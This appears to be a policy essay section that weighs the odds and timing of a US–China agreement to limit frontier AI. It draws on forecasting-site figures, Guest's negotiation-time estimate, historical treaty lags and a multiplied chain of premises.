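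It is still reasonable to oppose a halt today, because the danger is uncertain and a halt would have real drawbacks. It is harder to justify postponing the measures that would keep a halt possible. *Radical Optionality* argues for preparing to regulate instead of choosing between regulating now and doing nothing. Barnett's suggestions include tracking chips, renting computing power to small buyers instead of selling them chips, and making companies report dangerous capabilities to governments. These measures have drawbacks too, since renting would leave more computing power in the hands of a few large firms. But governments could drop them later if the danger proved smaller than feared, whereas they could not recall a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

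## Forecasts of when an agreement could come

Few people have published probabilities for a US–Chinese agreement on AI. Most of the figures come from forecasting websites, where often no more than a few dozen volunteers answer a question. Oliver Guest's 2023 estimate of how long an agreement would take is the most detailed.

### What the forecasting sites show

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has two similar questions about a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* asks whether the United States and China will sign one. In January 2025, forecasters gave a 35 percent chance that they would do so by 2030. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) asks whether both countries will be party to one. In July 2025, forecasters gave a 19 percent chance that they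 would be by 2030, and by October that had fallen to 16 percent.

Part of the gap arises because countries do not always ratify what they sign, so signature should always get the higher probability. The first two figures are also six months apart, and in between Trump took office and his government refused to sign the Paris declaration. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* listed the two questions together later in 2025, with signature at 26 percent and being party at 16 percent. If the two small groups of forecasters thought alike, they gave a signed treaty about a three in five chance (16 / 26) of having both countries as parties by the same date.

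The forecast for the signature question has since fallen further. In June 2026, a "US-China AI Treaty" question, probably the same one, stood at 12 percent in the list of questions related to Metaculus' *What will be the US : China ratio for private investment in AI*. That month, Metaculus also put the chance of an agreement to limit frontier AI development, which is closer to a substantive agreement, at 9 percent.

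| Question | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and China sign a treaty | January 2025 | 19 | 35% by 2030, 59% by 2035, 71% by 2040 |
| The same | Later in 2025 | 26 | 26% by 2030, 40% by 2035, 50% by 2040 |
| Probably the same | June 2026 | 31 | 12% by 2030, 36% by 2035, 45% by 2040 |
| Both are party to a treaty | July 2025 | Not shown | 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035, 40% by 2040 |
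| The same | October 2025 | 22 | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 |
| US and China agree to limit frontier AI development | June 2026 | 144 | 9% before 2029 |

In January 2025 the forecasts implied an 8 to 9 percent chance of signature each year, both before and after 2030. The June 2026 figures imply less than 4 percent a year until 2030 and about 6 percent a year for the five years after that. Forecasters have lowered the odds for both periods, but more for the years before 2030. That would make sense if they had lost hope of an agreement under the present American administration but not under the next one.

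These questions are worded fairly loosely. Going by the titles, a treaty that only monitored AI development would count for the first two, and the agreement to limit frontier AI would not have to be binding. The June figures predate the Hugging Face incident, the September summit and the midterms. Those events probably justify somewhat higher figures, but not much higher while Trump rejects a slowdown.

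Forecasters have also become less hopeful about weaker forms of cooperation. In October 2025, 44 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 40 percent chance that a new international organization focused on AI safety, with at least three G7 countries participating, would be created before 2029. By July 2026, the forecast had fallen to 35 percent, with 86 forecasters.

Manifold's play-money market *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* implied a 23 percent chance of a moratorium before 2034. To count, a formal, public agreement or coordinated policy must halt training or deployment above some threshold, with serious enforcement. The 23 percent seems high next to Metaculus's 36 percent by 2035 for a much weaker treaty. Very few people had traded in the Manifold market in March 2026, so its price is weak evidence.

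Experts who write about an agreement usually avoid numerical forecasts. Ten days before the September summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised readers not to count on the two leaders but not to count them out. The advice is sensible, but it can't be proved wrong because it is consistent with any result.

Scenario writers are more specific, and their assumptions can go out of date quickly. *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts from Metaculus and FLI*, from 2023, includes a scenario in which the United States leads the world towards a treaty banning training runs above about 10²⁸ operations. In that scenario, China resists at first, but it is at least five years behind and has no model as good as GPT-4. The best Chinese models are now only months behind, so a treaty would require much more from Beijing than in that scenario.

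### Guest's four years

Guest asked how long an agreement would take after a "risk awareness moment", the point at which enough of the right people are alarmed for costly measures to become possible. The term covers concern caused by a disaster, a speech or gradual persuasion, which makes it more useful here than "warning shot".

The agreement he considered would cover both the United States and China and ban training runs likely to produce powerful AI systems with harmful goals. He thought it 90 percent likely that such an agreement required a risk awareness moment among policy elites in at least one of the two countries. A moment in one country might be enough, because its alarmed government could offer the other something in return for joining.

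Guest put the chance of serious negotiations at only about 40 percent, even if elites and the public in both countries were alarmed and at least ten experienced people worked mainly on getting the agreement. He multiplied a 60 percent chance that the United States and its allies would informally agree on what they wanted by a 70 percent chance that serious talks with China would follow. He counted talks as serious if they would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe or the point of no return came first.

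He then averaged the negotiating times of five groups of past agreements.

| Group of agreements | Weight | Mean negotiating time |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian agreements on long-range nuclear weapons | 10% | 3.4 years |
| First agreements on major categories of nuclear weapons (SALT I, INF, NPT) | 20% | 3.9 years |
| Inspection agreements between the IAEA and richer non-nuclear states | 20% | 9.4 years |
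| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 years |

The weighted average is 4.5 years. Guest lowered it to four, mainly because he expected frightened leaders to hurry, and gave a 90 percent interval of two to eight years. This estimate covers the time from the risk awareness moment to signing. He thought it 70 percent likely that, within six months of signing, the agreement would be in force or countries would mostly be following it informally.

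The inspection agreements contribute 1.9 of the 4.5 years, but they are an odd comparison because they carried out an existing treaty and many of the states involved had no reason to rush. Without them, the average falls to 3.3 years. On the other hand, every group includes only agreements that governments finished, so the average leaves out long talks that collapsed.

A follow-up forecast in 2023 used Guest's four-year figure to estimate at least a 40 percent chance that an agreement would come in time to be useful. It estimated a 44 percent chance that American policy elites were already having a risk awareness moment and, if they were not, a 60 percent chance that they would have one by 2026. Its estimate of the time available relied on a review of forecasts, in which the median date for AI that could transform the world economy was 2045.

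The political part of this forecast has been fairly accurate. By September 2026, many members of Congress and company leaders were alarmed, though the president was not. The timing has been much less accurate because AI progress has accelerated sharply, and 2045 now looks far too late to plan around. Even if training methods improve only as fast as cautious estimates suggest, a fixed compute limit could lose most of its safety margin in Guest's four years. The 40 percent figure should therefore be lower today, perhaps much lower.

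If September 2026 was the risk awareness moment, Guest's method implies that an agreement would be signed in about September 2030, with a range of 2028 to 2034. If that moment can't come until a new president takes office in January 2029, the central estimate moves to early 2033.

### How long earlier agreements took

The historical cases give a rough test of Guest's interval. The lags below run from the shock to the signature or adoption of a binding text.

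| Shock | Binding text | Lag | Compared with 2–8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Notification and assistance conventions | 5 months | Faster |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Hotline | 8 months | Faster |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | 9 months | Faster |
| *Titanic*, 1912 | Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea | 1 year 9 months | Faster |
| SARS, 2003 | Revised health regulations | 2 years 2 months | Inside |
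| Ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol | 2 years 4 months | Inside |
| *Torrey Canyon*, 1967 | Two oil pollution conventions | 2 years 8 months | Inside |
| China's first nuclear test, 1964 | NPT | 3 years 8 months | Inside |
| Able Archer, 1983 | INF Treaty | 4 years 1 month | Inside |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Pandemic Agreement | At least 7 years to signature | Not yet known |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Convention on Nuclear Safety | Just over 8 years | Slightly slower |
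| Bhopal, 1984 | Convention on major industrial accidents | About 8½ years | Slightly slower |

A good 90 percent interval should miss about one of the twelve cases. Guest's misses six, four of them because governments took less than two years, so his range looks too narrow, particularly at the short end.

But most of the quick agreements required little of the strongest states. The test ban, the Montreal Protocol and the INF Treaty are better comparisons for a limit on AI, because each stopped something those states or their companies were already doing. They came between nine months and about four years after the shock. Measured from the start of talks on the subject, each took about five to six years.

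Governments that have already negotiated most of a text would therefore probably need less than four years, while those starting from nothing would probably need more. The United States and China have never negotiated limits on frontier AI. If they began in 2027 and took as long as those three agreements did, they would sign in 2032 or 2033.

Guest's figure of six months for entry into force also looks optimistic. The test ban took about two months and the Chernobyl notification convention one, but the Montreal Protocol took more than fifteen months and the oil pollution conventions more than five years. The table doesn't show how likely a shock is to lead to an agreement at all, because it measures lags, and cases such as Three Mile Island and WannaCry, which led to no agreement, have none.

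### Multiplying the six premises

The argument from crisis has six premises, which must all hold in the same episode. One way to turn it into a forecast is to estimate the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiply the results. The illustrative inputs below are for a binding limit on developing or running frontier AI by the end of 2030. A treaty that only kept AI out of nuclear launch decisions would be easier to reach, since both governments have already affirmed the principle.

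| Premise, given the earlier ones | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An alarming event or change of belief comes in time | 60% | 95% | 1.6 |
| 2. Both governments see a shared danger | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| 3. Their leaders are willing and able to commit | 25% | 60% | 2.4 |
| 4. They can deal on AI despite other quarrels | 40% | 80% | 2.0 |
| 5. A workable text and a forum are at hand | 50% | 85% | 1.7 |
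| *Agreement (1 to 5 multiplied)* | *0.6%* | *23%* | *39* |
| 6. It still restrains AI when it takes effect | 30% | 70% | 2.3 |
| *Agreement that works (all six multiplied)* | *0.2%* | *16%* | *90* |

The first premise has high numbers because much of the alarm already exists. The third has a low number partly because Trump will be president for about half of the period. The high values for premises 3 to 5 multiply to 41 percent, about the same as Guest's estimate of the chance of serious negotiations, so anyone who accepts his estimate should lean towards the high values.

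The second premise matters most. Moving it from its low to its high value triples the result, while having a text ready multiplies the result by only 1.7. This ranking depends on the inputs, but the wide range for the second premise has some basis in history. The Cuban missile crisis pushed the United States and the Soviet Union towards agreement, while Sputnik pushed them towards a race. Preparation has a larger effect if it also saves enough time to raise the value of the sixth premise.

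Chains like this can easily mislead. People tend to forget that each probability should assume the earlier steps have already happened. If Washington and Beijing both already believed that AI might escape everyone's control, their leaders would be much more willing to commit than they are now, so someone who uses today's willingness counts the same obstacle twice. Adding steps also lowers the result, because few people will give a step 98 percent even when that is the right estimate. Six steps at 80 percent each give 26 percent, and six at 70 percent give 12 percent.

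The chain also covers only one episode, but there may be several before 2031. If each of three scares had an independent 6 percent chance of producing an agreement, the chance of at least one agreement would be 17 percent (1 − 0.94³). The inputs also probably rise and fall together, because leaders who see a shared danger are more likely to set other quarrels aside. Multiplying the midpoints of all six ranges gives 2.7 percent, but if the values are equally likely to be all low or all high, the chance is 8 percent.

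The same equal weighting gives a 12 percent chance of an agreement, whether or not it works. This matches the June figure on Metaculus, but slightly different inputs could have produced 5 or 25 percent, so the match is not evidence for the estimate. About 10 percent seems a fair estimate for a binding limit by the end of 2030, and rather less for one that still restrains AI when it takes effect.

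### How forecasts about AI have fared

People who forecast AI have a mixed record even when predicting only a year ahead. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, scored 33 of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Forecasts of test scores have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. On a test of everyday computer tasks, forecasters expected 60 percent and models reached 72.6 percent. On a cybersecurity test, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

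In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly every group had underestimated AI. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records on other subjects, did worse than AI experts.

It is unclear how to correct a treaty forecast for this. Faster progress could make an agreement more likely by frightening leaders sooner, but it would also bring forward the point of no return. No one has a meaningful record of forecasting AI treaties either. Only one part of the Metaculus questions has resolved so far, on whether a treaty would exist by 2025, and forecasters gave that a 1 percent chance in the month it was due.

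### The red lines deadline and what to watch

In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures called on governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026 and to enforce them. These red lines would forbid certain uses and behaviours everywhere. With less than four weeks left, no such agreement exists, and governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. Trump and Xi could still announce something at their December meeting in Miami, but they could hardly negotiate enforcement by New Year.

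The leaders' statements so far should not count as meeting it. As Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out, even the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons was not a formal agreement. A Manifold question on whether there would be an AI treaty in 2026 also excludes non-binding declarations, and it requires at least three signatories, so a treaty between only the United States and China would not count.

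Some events should change the estimated chance of an agreement much more than others. If the estimate is 10 percent, an event five times as likely in a future that leads to an agreement as in one that does not should raise it to 36 percent. Another joint statement that humans should control AI should barely change the estimate, because such a statement is almost as likely in either future.

An exchange of draft clauses would be far more informative. Brookings describes a dialogue in which the two sides share assessments and safety practices, but stresses that it is not a negotiation. Putting one office in charge in each government would also help. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that in both countries the people who know how to test models are often not the ones with authority. In Washington, no single institution clearly handles model evaluation,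 release decisions or talks with China about the risks.

The estimate should rise if the United States passes a law that lets the government cap the growth of AI capabilities, or offers China limits that apply equally to both countries. It should also rise if Beijing decides to hold back a leading open-weight model on safety grounds or promptly reports an accident through the incident channel. It should fall if the trade truce collapses after 10 January 2027 or if China suspends the AI dialogue over Taiwan. The release of a dangerous open-weight model could make a treaty more likely but also less likely to work.
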